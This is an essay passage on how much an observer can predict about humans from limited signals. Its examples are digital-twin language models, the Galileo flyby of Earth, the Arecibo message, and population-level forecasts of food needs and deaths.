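Records of a person's answers help only a little in predicting how that person will answer new questions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite tests of "digital twins", language models that received more than 500 of a person's survey answers and had to predict that person's responses in new studies. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged only 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation, and a model with no information about the individual did only modestly worse. So for many new questions, most of what these models could predict came from what people have in common.

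### Earth from a passing spacecraft

A conversation or a card game puts the observer in direct contact with the person, but the Galileo spacecraft observed Earth from at least 960 kilometres away when it flew past in December 1990 on its way to Jupiter. Carl Sagan and colleagues used the flyby as a control experiment to test whether the spacecraft's instruments could detect life on a planet known to have it. They published the results in 1993.

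The spacecraft detected abundant oxygen and methane, which oxygen gradually destroys. At chemical equilibrium, Earth's atmosphere would not contain a single molecule of methane, so something had to be replacing it. Large areas of land also absorbed red light but reflected much more of the light just beyond red. Chlorophyll gives plants this sharp edge in their spectrum, and no common rock or soil has it. Sagan and colleagues considered the gases and the pigment together strong evidence of life.

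The evidence of intelligence came from radio. Galileo picked up narrow-band, pulsed, fixed-frequency signals between about 4 and 5 megahertz. Sagan and colleagues attributed them to technology because natural sources such as lightning and the aurora produce signals that spread over many frequencies or drift.

The cameras' sharpest pictures covered parts of Australia and Antarctica at a resolution of about a kilometre, and showed no cities, farms or roads. At that scale, a person lying on the ground takes up about a millionth of a pixel. Sagan had helped with a similar search of several thousand weather satellite photographs in 1966. The few clear signs of intelligence in them included a grid that loggers had cut in a Canadian forest.

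None of this evidence identifies humans. The oxygen and the pigment were there long before humans, and most of the methane would remain detectable without them. The radio signals show that something on Earth builds transmitters, but not what kind of body it has. They are also a poor test of whether humans are present. A spacecraft with the same instruments passing in 1890 would have found the gases and the pigment but no broadcasts, although more than a billion people were alive. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has used radio for little more than a century.

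The information that reaches a distant observer also depends on the receiver. Galileo sampled the transmissions too slowly to recover speech or music, but a better receiver might have picked up a television programme, which shows human bodies directly. By the telephone theorem, information can last only if nearly every step passes it on. No natural process carries the shape of a human body across space in that way, but a deliberate signal can.

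In 1974 Frank Drake, with help from Sagan and others, sent a 1,679-bit message from the Arecibo radio telescope towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. It includes a stick figure, a typical human height, Earth's population and an outline of the structure of DNA. The message leaves out most of the species profile, but a receiver who decoded it would learn far more about humans than the Galileo spacecraft could.

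### Totals that need only a count

Some queries concern the combined effect of many people, far from any one person's body. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes a sled on a slope. Billions of things could affect its speed, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets nearly the same speed every time. Food demand can likewise be estimated from a few numbers. If 8 billion people need an average of about 2,300 kilocalories a day, together they need about 18 trillion.

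Individual differences almost disappear from such a total. If people's needs typically differ from the average by 500 kilocalories, the average for 10,000 randomly chosen people is typically within 5 kilocalories of the average for everyone, an error of about 0.2%. Shared differences do not cancel, so a good forecast for 8 billion people needs a few more numbers. It requires average age and body size, because a population with many small children needs less food. Predicting how many crops farmers must grow also requires knowing how much meat people eat, because about a third of the world's crop calories go to animals.

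In a typical recent year, about 7.6 people in every 1,000 die, or 61 million out of 8 billion. If deaths were independent, chance would change the total by only about 8,000. The population's age matters much more. People in Japan live unusually long, but the country's death rate is close to 13 per 1,000 because so many of them are old.

In most human populations, an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, while in mice it doubles within months. The category "human" therefore adds information beyond a headcount. Someone who knows that a population is human and how old its members are can make a fair forecast of deaths without examining anyone.

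The forecast fails when one cause affects many people at once. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to almost 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, far more than independent chance could produce. In those years, deaths in one country helped predict deaths in another, even for someone who knew the usual death rates and people's ages. The latent variable therefore had to include the pandemic, as it had to include ancestry for local groups.

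With a complete table of everyone's energy needs, we could predict food demand without the category "human". Nobody has such a table, but the number of humans and a few averages give nearly the same total. Most disputes about who counts as human have little effect on that number. Including the roughly 15 million embryos less than two weeks old would raise it by 0.2% and barely change the amount of food needed.

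The choice of signs matters more. In a highly literate country before 2020, an observer could reasonably have estimated how much food the adults needed by counting the authors of fluent text. Language models now produce a large share of that text, and they need electricity instead of food, so the same method would overestimate the food needed. An observer who counted warm bodies with human DNA would not have to change methods.
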